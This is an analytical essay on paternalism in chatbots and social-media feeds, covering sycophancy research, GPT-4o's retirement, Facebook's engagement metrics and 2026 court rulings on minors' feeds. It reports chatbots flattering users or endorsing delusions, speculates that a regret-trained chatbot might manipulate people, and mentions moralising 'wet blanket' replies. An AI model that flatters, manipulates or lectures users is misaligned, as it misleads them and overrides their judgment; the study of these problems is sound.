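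Lee cites a simulation at Georgia Tech in which telling chatbots not to just agree cut replies that went along with a user's delusions by 73.8%. But *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found that sycophancy is closely tied to a model's useful ability to take in new information from a conversation. A chatbot should believe Dana when she says that her book is for children, but not when she says that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Training it to discount what users tell it could make it less likely to accept either claim.

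### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored in April 2025 was still known for being eager to please, and some people grew attached to it. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI removed it in August 2025, when GPT-5 came out, but reversed the decision within 24 hours, after an outcry from paying customers. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said newer models had the warmth people had asked for and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure may understate the demand, because OpenAI had brought the model back only for paying subscribers.

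*#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026) called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" and complained of broken promises and too little notice. Some users began building their own versions of GPT-4o (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*).

Going by OpenAI's stated reasons, the model's retirement was not paternalistic, because withdrawing an unpopular product does not override customers for their own good. If the company also wanted to protect attached users from themselves, it was acting paternalistically. This was hard paternalism towards those who understood the model's habits and wanted it anyway. The reversal of the April update is easier to defend as soft paternalism, because those users had no reason to think that the praise had become automatic, and so their approval was poorly informed.

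Users who miss GPT-4o often say they miss its warmth, which may not be the harmful part. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied whether the chatbot's answers were friendly or machine-like. The tone made no significant difference to how right people thought they were or how willing they were to make amends, but whether the chatbot endorsed them did. A company could therefore drop the automatic agreement and keep the friendly manner. OpenAI now lets users choose a friendly style and adjust the chatbot's warmth. Still, someone who found comfort in the old model has lost something, even if the habits that comforted them harmed other people.

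A chatbot that disagrees with its users also needs a standard for when they are wrong. Cheng and colleagues used the verdicts of Reddit readers, supported by checks with paid raters, and acknowledge that their results probably reflect American norms. A chatbot trained to that standard would apply those norms to family quarrels in Lagos or Seoul.

### A chatbot that people ask to push back

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, propose a way to get the benefits of disagreement without imposing it. They want every provider of language models to offer at least one widely available opt-in mode that it has trained and tested for users' long-term well-being instead of their immediate approval.

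Users would also choose a role for the chatbot. A "concierge" does what they ask, a "collaborator" thinks the problem through with them, and a "coach" challenges them. When the chatbot pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it, change the goal or switch the chatbot's role at any time. If someone asked night after night whether a date who had stopped replying was still interested, the chatbot might point out the pattern and ask whether they wanted a different kind of help.

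To train such a mode, a company needs a better signal than a thumbs-up. Anderson and colleagues suggest asking willing users days or weeks later about regret, progress towards their goals or satisfaction with life. Because such answers are scarce, they also suggest signals that are easier to collect, such as whether a reply invites the user to consider the other person's view, or a model's prediction of how a conversation will turn out, based on part of it.

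The paper responds to the charge of paternalism by proposing that the user choose the mode, hear the reasons and keep the last word. By Dworkin's conditions, this is a good answer, because someone who asks for a coach has consented to being challenged. The case resembles that of Alice, who asked her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food, except that this chatbot would give way if the user insisted. The paper is less convincing when it compares a good chatbot to a parent who refuses a child candy, because the word "paternalism" comes from that relationship. Its other examples, therapists and mentors, suit the proposal better because adults usually choose them.

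Anderson and colleagues concede that letting users opt in does not remove all paternalism. They want outsiders to be able to audit defaults, labels and screen design, because these can still steer people. They also accept that well-being is hard to measure and that follow-up questions could invade users' privacy. They reply that companies already optimise for engagement, which can shape people's lives without anyone checking the results.

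The right to overrule the chatbot can weaken the coaching mode, because a user who chose it after reflection can switch it off late at night when they want reassurance. Removing that option would make the mode more effective but more paternalistic. The people most easily swayed by flattery may also never turn the mode on, and would then keep the default, which the proposal doesn't change.

Anderson and colleagues avoid committing to one philosophical theory of well-being, but a training score has to favour some outcomes over others. A person who gives up an exhausting ambition may make less progress towards their goals but be more satisfied with life. A chatbot rewarded when people report less regret might learn to persuade them that they chose well.

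### What the companies say they aim for

OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says that the company does not aim to hold people's attention and cares less about time spent than about whether users leave having done what they came for. It also says that OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, return visits are a better measure than session length, because the reflective self decides whether to visit. But Cheng and colleagues' participants were more inclined to return to the chatbot that flattered them, so return visits could reward the same fault as thumbs-up ratings.

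In the same statement, OpenAI says that when someone asks whether to break up with a boyfriend, ChatGPT should help them think instead of giving an answer. This keeps the company's judgment out of the relationship, but users who want a blunt opinion get questions instead, because OpenAI has decided that this is a better way for them to make up their minds. OpenAI later added tests for replies that encourage unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and by January 2026 it was promising fewer "preachy" responses and more freedom for adults.

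Anthropic presents its work against sycophancy as part of protecting users' well-being. It also tracks the opposite fault, which testing only for sycophancy would miss. In one comparison, Sonnet 5 was less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6 but gave slightly more "wet blanket" responses, which Anthropic defines as excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

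## Ranking for the user's good at Facebook and on Bluesky

In January 2018, Facebook began to show people more posts from friends and family and fewer from publishers and businesses. Mark Zuckerberg said the change was for users' well-being. Research suggested that interacting with other people was better for them than passive consumption, and he thought that watching videos and reading news was too often "just a passive experience", as Nieman Lab's *Facebook drastically changes News Feed to make it "good for people"* (2018) reported. He expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it.

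### Facebook's points for meaningful interaction

Facebook had a second reason, which it publicised less. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, uses leaked documents to show that likes, comments and reshares fell throughout 2017. Staff feared that people would eventually stop using the site. An employee in an internal training video gave both reasons, citing an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies with too much video and saying that people would probably leave an app that was bad for them.

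Facebook needed a target metric, which it called "meaningful social interactions". *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN Business report on the same leak, lists the points Facebook settled on for the first half of 2018.

| Interaction | Points |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

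A comment of about five words was long enough to count as significant. Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. It used the total to measure how well the feed was doing, and arranged the feed to raise that total.

Suppose that friends' interactions count in full. A grandmother's birthday photo that gets 60 likes from friends earns 60 points. A post about immigration on which eight strangers each leave a five-word insult earns 8 × 30 × 0.3 = 72. Eight kind comments from friends would have earned 240, so the formula favoured the conversations that Facebook wanted. But most people have a limited number of friends, while a post that spreads can attract thousands of strangers, and the formula scored cruel comments the same way as kind ones.

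Facebook developed the weights in little more than a month. It surveyed over 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful, and learned that whom they interacted with mattered more than how. Many cared little whether others reshared their posts, yet a reshare with added text could count as much as a comment. Facebook also used experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments, to predict how many more posts people would write as a result. The weights therefore partly reflected what kept people posting, not only what they found meaningful. Jenna Burrell, a researcher at the nonprofit Data & Society, pointed out that the document mentions no survey about the content of posts or comments.

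By the company's measures, the change worked at first. In *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (Huddleston, 2018), Zuckerberg reported a drop of roughly 50 million hours of use a day and presented it as good for Facebook in the long run. Tests in August 2018 showed that the new ranking had slowed the fall in comments and mostly raised the number of daily users. The drop in use may not have lasted, since according to a 2019 research note, the new measure also increased revenue and the time people spent looking at their feeds over 2018.

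When Facebook surveyed users repeatedly in the summer of 2018, many said that their feeds had got worse. They found posts from close connections more trustworthy and more meaningful, as Facebook had hoped, but the effects of boosting comments and reshares outweighed this benefit, according to the documents. Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained that his staff felt pressure to "make bad content or underperform". He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that white people are guilty of saying, which drew 16,000 comments, many from people attacking the list or arguing about race. If each had counted as a significant comment between strangers, the comments alone would have earned 144,000 points.

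Political parties told Facebook's researchers similar stories. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had moved its posts from 50% negative to 80% negative. Parties in Spain said they tried to attack their opponents less harshly, but used what worked.

These complaints deserve slightly less weight because publishers had lost traffic and political parties had a motive to blame Facebook for their own insults. An internal memo from November 2018 found that articles with more negative comments got more clicks, but a provocative article could attract both negative comments and clicks under any ranking. Facebook's tests of a possible fix are better evidence. One part of the ranking formula, "downstream MSI", promoted posts that were likely to attract comments or further shares as people reshared them. In early tests, reducing its influence on posts about health and civic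 matters reduced the spread of false content.

The measure was therefore misspecified, even though Facebook had presented it as a way to improve well-being. It counted quarrels as meaningful interactions, left out how comments affected the people who read them, and encouraged publishers to provoke more comments. It also worked poorly in some countries. Facebook found in April 2018 that it was losing daily Android users in India because of the measure, and by September it had chosen 11 countries where it combined the measure with more video.

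Facebook corrected the formula in stages. In 2019 it began surveying people about who their closest friends were, as it announced in *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (2019), and asked some users whether posts were worth their time. In spring 2020 it applied the fix for downstream MSI to health and civic content. The "angry" emoji, which had started at 5 points like every other reaction, was cut to 1.5 and was due to fall to zero that October. Staff had also considered 0.5, and asked the communications team which figure would be easier to defend in public.

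Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, also proposed extending the downstream repair to other kinds of content. By her account, Zuckerberg was open to testing it but would not launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact". Facebook had introduced MSI as a proxy for people's good, but two years later it could reject a repair meant to make the feed better for people because the repair lowered MSI. In August 2021, however, the company expanded tests that gave less weight to how likely users were to comment on or share political posts.

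Facebook denied that it had ignored its researchers. Nick Clegg, then its vice president of global affairs, wrote in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021) that the newspaper had quoted selectively, and that the company could reasonably turn down a proposal whose drawbacks outweighed its benefits. Facebook spokespeople said that the company had run three tests of the measure before launch, and that American partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Some independent researchers share part of this scepticism. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common beliefs that the average person sees a lot of problematic content and that algorithms are largely responsible.

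The defence is stronger against the criticism that Facebook divided society than against the criticism that it chose a bad measure, because Facebook's own staff made the second criticism and the company changed the weights. Clegg also argued in 2021 that research on social media and well-being was still at an early stage. If so, it was also at an early stage in 2018, when Zuckerberg used such research to justify showing people less of the video they had been choosing to watch.

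### Click-Gap and the charge of epistemic paternalism

After addressing low-quality conversations, Facebook turned to low-quality websites. *Remove, Reduce, Inform* (Rosen and Lyons, April 2019) introduced Click-Gap, a signal that helps identify sites that do much better on Facebook than elsewhere. It compares the clicks a site gets from Facebook with the site's place in the web's network of links.

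Suppose two sites each get a million clicks a month from Facebook. The first, a newspaper, has links with about 30,000 other sites, while the second, which invents stories about celebrities dying, has links with only 40. Click-Gap pushes the second site's posts down the feed without checking whether any story is true, so it is also a proxy. A new local paper that finds nearly all its readers on Facebook could look much like the hoax site, and a hoaxer might avoid being demoted by arranging for more links.

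Some philosophers regard Click-Gap as epistemic paternalism. Alvin Goldman introduced the term in 1991 for controlling what information people get, without consulting them, so that they form more accurate beliefs. One of his examples was the law of evidence, which lets a judge keep a defendant's earlier crimes from the jury because jurors would give them too much weight. Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defended epistemic paternalism in a 2013 book, arguing that people tend to be overconfident in their own judgement, so those who most need help with their reasoning are unlikely to ask for it. He thought an interference was justified only if there was good evidence that it would improve the beliefs of the people it affected.

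For a feed, that evidence has to go beyond how often people see falsehoods, because a reader who sees fewer false stories may believe just as many. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* found that Facebook's emergency changes to its feed after the 2020 US election systematically reduced misinformation. The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment that measured beliefs directly. One of its alternative feeds made people's factual judgements more accurate than either engagement ranking or random order did. Ranking can therefore improve beliefs, though the experiment used a different method from Click-Gap.

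Donohue (2023), in *Click-Gap, paternalism, and tech giants' relationships with their users*, sets out the case that Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham make against Click-Gap. They call an act epistemically paternalistic if it meets two conditions:

- The person acts irrespective of what they believe the other person's wishes to be.
- They act just because they judge that it will, or might, make the other person epistemically better off.

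Facebook applied Click-Gap to everyone and said it wanted people to be better informed, so Rubel, Castro and Pham conclude that Click-Gap is paternalistic. They still think it is justified, because everyone it affects could reasonably endorse it.

Donohue doubts that it meets either. A company that sells advertising is unlikely to have acted only to improve its users' beliefs, and some evidence suggests that it had considered their wishes. In *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019), Facebook lists a signal of this kind under content that is "broadly disliked", next to clickbait and pages full of disruptive adverts. It puts misinformation in another group, of things that some people "might want to see" but that the company considers bad for the community. On this account, Click-Gap gave users what they had asked for and the demotion of misinformation protected other people, so neither is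 paternalistic.

However, this is Facebook's own account of its motives, and some people may still enjoy content that is widely disliked. If Facebook aimed partly to correct the beliefs of people who enjoy the hoax site, that part of its aim was paternalistic. The paternalism would be soft towards readers who mistake the stories for news, and hard towards those who know the stories are invented and like them anyway.

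A defender of Click-Gap can add that nobody chose the earlier ranking either, and Donohue agrees that users have no special claim to any particular order of posts. This answers the complaint that Click-Gap replaced a feed users had freely chosen, but it leaves other objections open. Suppose a library has always displayed its most borrowed books, and a new librarian moves the ones she thinks foolish to the basement. Readers did not choose the old display, but they can still object that she is now sorting books by what she wants them to believe. People who had no say in either arrangement can complain about both. Donohue similarly concludes that users have no complaint against Click-Gap itself, but do have one about having so little control over the feed.

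Donohue also thinks paternalism is the wrong test, because the easiest way for a company to pass it is not to care about its users. That is a fair criticism of a definition based on motives, although a company could also pass by asking its users. Donohue is wary of a right to opt out of Click-Gap because it could defeat the purpose of reducing misinformation in society, which is not a paternalistic reason.

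Donohue thinks the better test is who is entitled to make the decision. A parent may insist that a child wear a coat in freezing weather, but usually not that the coat be blue. The decision about how to arrange Facebook's feed belongs partly to its users and to society, because the site is so large, because people depend on it for contacts they can't easily find elsewhere, and because users helped to build it. Donohue leaves open how they should share the decision. In *Recommending With, Not For*, Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues (2025) argue that users and others affected by a recommender should help design it and decide how to judge it. Otherwise, they argue, even designers who have studied their users carefully still decide what counts as good for everyone.

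### Three feeds on Bluesky

Most of what outsiders know about Facebook's corrections comes from leaks. Bluesky is a social network that lets people build their own feeds, so researchers could write the rankings themselves. William Brady and colleagues did this for a study published in Nature in 2026. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users, all Democrats or Republicans, to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election.

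One feed imitated the engagement ranking of X and Meta, and another was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", reduced the influence of the most extreme users. The researchers analysed about 20 million posts and surveyed the participants every week.

Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* reports that the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it, compared with the chronological feed. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) puts the post-election rise in political posts at 57.3%, so the figure of nearly 80% may describe outrage alone. If a quarter of the posts in a feed were political, a 57.3% rise would bring that share to about 39%.

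The engagement-based feed also led people to overestimate the hostility between the parties in their network. Kellogg Insight reports that they underestimated how acceptable others found toxic posts, the opposite of what the team had expected. Brady suggests that they saw toxic posts mostly in the middle of fights, and took the fights as a sign that people disapproved of the posts.

Participants did not post, like or share differently depending on their feed, and hardly any of them engaged with the most divisive material. In the earlier cases, engagement was a poor proxy because a user's own clicks misrepresented what that user wanted. Here, another reason was that a small, very active group supplied most of the engagement with extreme posts, and the algorithm used that engagement to decide what to show everyone else.

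The third feed contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement-based one, and people who used it judged more accurately how acceptable others found toxic posts. After the election, they also reported enjoying Bluesky more than people with the engagement-based feed did, which suggests that a feed can be calmer without being less enjoyable.

The two university summaries differ on how this feed works, which affects how paternalistic it would be as a default. Brady told Kellogg Insight that the team made no decision about content and only evened out how much each user was heard. Northwestern says that the feed also made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive conversation more likely. If so, it applied a standard of good conversation that its users hadn't chosen. Evening out the voices also requires a standard, that a feed should represent the people in a network equally. But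 that standard is easier to defend as fairness to those people than as a judgement about what is good for the reader.

Representing a network accurately is also harder than removing its angriest posts. In the simulated feeds of *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, engagement ranking led people to overestimate how common moral, emotional and partisan political posts were. A bridging algorithm reduced such posts, but people underestimated how common some of these types were. A feed designed to calm its readers could therefore make them think their society is more peaceful than it is.

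The experiment lasted only two months, and Bluesky's users lean left. Participants reported their own enjoyment, and the benefit appeared only after an unusually bitter election, when people may have been especially glad of some quiet. The engagement-based feed was also the researchers' imitation, without the years of testing that have gone into Facebook's or X's. The experiment is good evidence that a feed can limit extreme users without making people miserable. For a company, it is much weaker evidence of whether people would still be using the app a year later, or how many adverts they would see.

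### If there must be a default

If the third feed is better, a platform could make it the default and let people switch. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defend this kind of policy in *Nudge* (2008). They imagine the director of a school cafeteria who finds that children eat more of whatever comes first. She could put the fruit first, put the cake first, or leave the order to chance, but there has to be some order, and what the children choose depends on it. She therefore can't simply let them have what they would choose on their own. Thaler and Sunstein think she should pick the order she believes will leave the children best off.

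Thaler and Sunstein call an arrangement of choices a nudge if it predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or significantly changing their incentives, and if people can easily avoid it. They call the general policy "libertarian paternalism". It aims to make people better off by their own judgement while leaving them free to do something else. Many nudges may not be paternalistic by Dworkin's definition, since it is unclear that putting the fruit first in a cafeteria interferes with anybody's liberty or autonomy.

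The argument is in one respect stronger for feeds than for cafeterias, because an engagement-based feed already steers people towards what they are likely to click on, whereas a cafeteria can put its dishes in an order that nobody intended. A feed that aims at people's good would therefore replace existing steering. But the need for a default does not show that the company's idea of people's good should decide it. The company could ask new users to choose a feed, or use the one that most people pick after trying several. Both options would still involve some influence, such as the order in which the company lists the feeds, but they would leave more of the judgement to users.

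How easily people can leave a ranked feed also matters. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, last updated in June 2026, Facebook users can open a "Following" tab to see the newest posts first. They can also press "Show less", which temporarily lowers the score of similar posts. None of the controls it lists lets someone keep the ranked feed but change the weight on comments, as X users could change the weight on each value in Jahanbakhsh and colleagues' experiment. A person who objects to one correction has to give up the entire ranking, which is a lot to lose for someone who follows 500 accounts.

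Karen Yeung, a legal scholar, argued in a 2017 article that systems like these are much more powerful than ordinary nudges, and called them "hypernudges". A cafeteria shows everyone the same display, and anyone can see that the fruit comes first. A child who walks past it to the cake on Monday can do the same on Tuesday. A feed is arranged differently for each person, for reasons they can't see, and changes in response to what they do. Someone who resolves to ignore videos of arguments may then be shown videos of people reacting to arguments. Avoiding such a nudge takes constant effort, and people can hardly compare what they see with friends whose feeds are different.

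Yeung's objection applies to engagement-based feeds as much as to corrected ones, so it is not a reason to keep ranking by engagement. It does help distinguish between kinds of correction. Click-Gap applied one rule to every site, did not adapt to the reader's weaknesses, and was announced publicly, so it was close to placing fruit at the front of a cafeteria. The 2018 change was closer to a hypernudge. People knew they would see more from their friends, but the weights were secret, and the feed predicted for each person which posts would get a reaction. A feed that detected when someone was lonely and showed them a friend's post at that moment might do them good, but they would have little chance to notice the influence or refuse it.

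Whoever arranges the display may also want something for themselves. The cafeteria director in Thaler and Sunstein's example could instead maximise profit, or favour the suppliers who offer her the biggest bribes. In 2018, Facebook believed that what was good for its users was also good for the company. That could be true, since an app that makes people unhappy may well lose them, but the belief is convenient enough to deserve suspicion. A company's priorities are clearer when its interests conflict with its users' good. When Stepanov proposed a fix that might have reduced engagement, Zuckerberg put engagement first.

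Donohue suggests judging each change by what it does, because outsiders rarely know a company's motives, but they often don't know what it does either. Without the leak, they would have known that Facebook was promoting conversation between friends, but not that a stranger's insult could count nine times as much as a like.

One response is to give the choice to someone with less to gain. A legislature can set some defaults by law, though it has interests too. Users can also set their own. WIRED's *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement* describes a study that outside researchers ran with Meta employees, in which volunteers' feedback changes how Facebook ranks their posts over several months. Bluesky goes further by letting people use feeds that outsiders have built. Somebody still has to decide what new users see before they choose a feed, and many people never change the default.

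## Courts and laws that limit feeds for minors

In 2026, American courts began to settle some of these questions for users under 18. The furthest-reaching case began in December 2023, when New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta, alleging that Facebook and Instagram harmed the state's children.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

In March 2026, a jury found that Meta had broken New Mexico's consumer-protection law 75,000 times. It set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, which came to $375 million. To count the violations, the jurors had to work out how many New Mexicans under 18 had used Meta's platforms but would have stayed away if they had known the risks.

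A day later, a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube had been a substantial factor in harming a 20-year-old woman, who said that a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health. It awarded her $3 million and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). Her lawyers focused on features such as autoplay and endless scrolling because Section 230, a 1996 law, shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Meta appealed in July, and YouTube said it would too.

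Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard the rest of the New Mexico case without a jury and gave his ruling on 6 August in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He declared that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal category that New Mexico's courts had previously applied to such things as a smoky junkyard and a leaking sewage plant. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, most of it for mental health treatment, and to follow a long list of rules for five years. (A separate $25 billion penalty that New Mexico won in October concerns the handling of user data, as Knauth and Novak Jones (2026), in *Meta has strong chance of getting $25 billion New Mexico penalty slashed*, explain.)

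| Subject | Rule for New Mexico users under 18 |
|---|---|
| Time | At most 90 hours a month on Facebook and Instagram combined |
| Notifications | None from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, except urgent alerts and messages from people they are connected to |
| Like counts | Hidden unless a parent agrees to show them |
| Chatbots | No romantic or sexualised conversations |
| Warnings | A daily screen during a new user's first month, on subjects such as safe use and how to reset the feed, and a weekly banner with links to safety information |

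During the trial, Meta compared itself to a factory that pollutes the air. It argued that a court may order such a factory to stop its emissions but not to close. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and used it against Meta, treating the platforms as the factory, the posts and adverts as its product, and the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the pollution.

Biedscheid found that Meta had contributed substantially to a mental health crisis among New Mexico's young people. Zachary Ward, an expert for the state, estimated that 21% of the 11- to 17-year-olds who had a mental health problem would not have had it without social media. Three experts for Meta replied that studies do not definitively show that social media causes such harm, but Biedscheid thought they had ignored too much of the evidence.

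Their caution is partly justified for a figure as precise as 21%. Ward used medical research and a 2023 survey of students, and he adjusted for other factors that the survey recorded. But a survey taken at one time cannot easily show whether Instagram made teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers turned to Instagram. The estimate also covers social media as a whole, so it does not show how much of the harm comes from ranking by engagement.

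ABC News reports that Meta says teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex" and cannot be traced to any one app. Biedscheid partly agreed. He noted that more American teenagers use YouTube and TikTok daily than Instagram, and he reduced the fund because other companies share the blame. In July, Meta said it would also appeal against the New Mexico jury's verdict. If it appeals against the August order and posts a bond, the five years will not run until the appeal is over.

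### What the order does about ranking

Narayanan testified that instead of optimising for engagement, Meta could aim at educational goals, ask users more often what they truly value, or measure value over the long run rather than in short experiments. Biedscheid cited this testimony, found that features built to raise engagement harmed teenagers, and accepted that recommendations can lead them down rabbit holes. But he granted "no abatement relief relative to the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms".

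He gave two main reasons. First, New Mexico's requests were "vague and aspirational", and granting them would be like putting a factory into receivership to clean up its smoke. Second, they would change how Meta displays posts, and so would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also declined to restrict autoplay and endless scrolling, on similar legal grounds and because a rule that bound only Meta could cripple it while leaving its competitors unaffected. KANW (2026) reports that Torrez called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws still limit what his office can do for children online.

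The order bars Meta from recommending the account of anyone under 18 to an adult who is not already connected to them. According to an internal Meta document from 2019, 26% of the people Instagram recommended to "groomers" were teenagers. The order does not change how Meta ranks posts, so within the 90 hours Meta may still show a teenager whatever its models predict will hold their attention.

Biedscheid's complaint about vagueness points to a problem that any regulator would face. Showing that engagement is the wrong objective is much easier than writing down the right one, and a court order has to be precise enough for both sides to tell whether the company is obeying it. They could tell with a limit of 90 hours, but not with an instruction to "optimise for well-being".

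### California's law on addictive feeds

California's legislature restricted minors' feeds, which Biedscheid would not do. Its law SB 976 bars platforms from giving minors "addictive feeds", meaning feeds personalised from their past behaviour, unless a parent consents. It also limits a minor's feed to an hour a day by default, which a parent can change (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law*). Teenagers can still search for posts and read those from accounts they follow. Losing the personalised feed could reduce their use considerably even without the time limit, since Twitter's users saw far fewer posts a day with a chronological feed.

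Meta, TikTok and Google, which owns YouTube, asked a federal court to block these provisions while their lawsuits continued. They relied on a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that a platform's decisions about moderating content are protected speech. Meta stressed in its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025) that its employees write the content rules and design the algorithms that select posts.

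On 5 August, a day before the New Mexico order, Judge Edward Davila refused the companies' request because he found that they were unlikely to win. He reasoned that moderation can express a view, since a decision to ban posts about self-harm rests on a moral judgment. In his view, though, a platform shows someone cat videos because a model predicts that the person will watch them, not because the platform wants to express a view about cats. He called the resulting feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests".

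A feed reflects users' perceived preferences, which a model infers from their behaviour. These can differ from what users want: Milli and colleagues' audit of X found that users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm chose for them. If a feed accurately reflected what teenagers wanted, it would still carry no message from the company, but a law against it would be harder to defend. California therefore has to argue either that feeds misrepresent what teenagers want or that some of what teenagers want is bad for them.

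Davila's reasoning also implies, oddly, that a paternalistic feed would be harder for the state to regulate than one that ranks by engagement alone. A company that ranked posts by what it considered good for teenagers would be making the kind of value judgment that he thinks can count as speech, so it would have a better claim to constitutional protection.

Other judges have reached different conclusions about which rules the First Amendment allows. Biedscheid thought that rules on ranking would probably violate it but that hiding like counts would not, because the counts have little to do with the content of posts. The federal appeals court for California reached nearly the opposite conclusion in September 2025. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rejects NetChoice's Attack on California's Addictive Feed Regulation*, a summary by a privacy group that supports SB 976, reports that the court let the law's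 rules on feeds take effect but blocked a rule letting parents turn off like counts, because it regulated content.

The companies' challenge is now before the same appeals court. Davila refused on 21 August to suspend the law during the appeal, and MediaPost's *Platforms Push Appeals Court To Block Restrictions On Recommendations* (2026) reports that in September the companies asked the appeals court to suspend it. Meta says the restrictions would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). In October, California asked the court to uphold the law.

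Mackey (2026), in *California's "Addictive Feeds" Law Violates Teens' First Amendment Rights*, raises a different free-speech objection for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. He argues that minors have their own right to receive posts that other people have written. Davila's mirror comparison does not rebut this, because a teenager's interest in hearing from strangers does not depend on whether the software that finds them is expressing anything. A gay teenager in a small town may rely on recommendations to find people like himself, and may not want to explain to his parents why he needs their consent. He could still search for such people, so the law makes them harder to find but does not cut him off from them.

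### Mill's exception for children

In the classic objection to restricting people for their own good, John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may use force or social pressure against an adult only to prevent harm to others. The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". This harm principle would rule out a 90-hour cap for a 30-year-old whose scrolling hurts nobody else.

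Mill made an exception to his harm principle for children and for young people below the legal age of adulthood. He thought that anyone who still needs looking after also needs protection from their own actions. The age of adulthood is 18 in most American states, so if the exception is taken literally, a 17-year-old there cannot appeal to the harm principle against either the cap or SB 976.

Mill reserved the harm principle for people "in the maturity of their faculties". This reason for excluding children applies less well to a 17-year-old who drives to work and is choosing a university than to a 13-year-old. An internal Meta presentation from 2020 described the teenage brain as about 80% mature, with the remaining development in the region responsible for judgment, planning and foresight. This supports some special protection for teenagers, but a percentage of brain maturity does not measure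 how well a person makes decisions. Brains also keep developing after 18, so biology does not explain why the protection should end at that age.

Mill also believed that people develop judgment by using it, much as they develop muscles. If society protects the young to prepare them to run their own lives, it should loosen the protection as they grow up. California's law and Biedscheid's order treat all minors alike, so a teenager can go overnight from a restricted feed to an unrestricted one. A rule closer to Mill's purpose would let 17-year-olds lift some of the limits themselves.

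The information screens suit that purpose better, because a teenager who learns how to reset a feed can use that knowledge as an adult. Mill accepted warnings even for adults. He approved of labels on poisons because no buyer could want to be unaware that a drug is poisonous.

### A cap on hours or a rule on design

Unlike the 90-hour cap, which restricts teenagers' use of the app, the rule on notifications restricts Meta. Suppose Maya spends 100 hours a month on Instagram, mostly talking to friends who have moved away, and Leo spends 60 hours, mostly after midnight, on videos he later wishes he had skipped. The cap would cut Maya's use by ten hours and leave Leo's unchanged. The rule on notifications may help Leo if notifications are what draw him in, and it leaves both of them free to open the app whenever they like.

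The cap misses Leo because it relies on time spent, the same flawed proxy that engagement-based feeds use, though the court treats more hours as a harm rather than a success. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, two sessions of the same length can leave one user ten times better off than the other, and a time limit would treat them alike. The cap does catch extreme use. According to testimony based on Meta's data, the heaviest 1% of New Mexico's teenage Facebook users spend at least 290 minutes a day on it, and at that rate they would reach the limit by the nineteenth day of the month.

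Biedscheid's order is also stricter than California's time limit in that parents can't lift the cap, while parents in California can change the limit. It therefore overrides parents' choices as well as their children's.

A limit on everyone can sometimes give people what they want but cannot get alone. Mill argued in *Principles of Political Economy* (1848) that if factory workers all wanted a nine-hour day, but none could afford to stop before the others, a law could carry out their judgment instead of overruling it. Teenagers who stay on Instagram mainly because their friends are there might welcome a shared limit for the same reason. However, Biedscheid did not base the cap on any such wish, and the cap covers only two apps, so the friends could move to TikTok.

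A rule that binds only the company can still be paternalistic. Dworkin discussed a ban on making cigarettes in an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism* (1972). The ban restricts manufacturers to protect smokers, who are harmed only with their own cooperation, whereas a polluting factory harms its neighbours without theirs. Meta therefore conceded more than it needed to with its factory comparison, because teenagers on Instagram are in this respect more like smokers than neighbours. Their schools, families and local hospitals are more like neighbours, and Biedscheid counted the burden on them as part of the nuisance.

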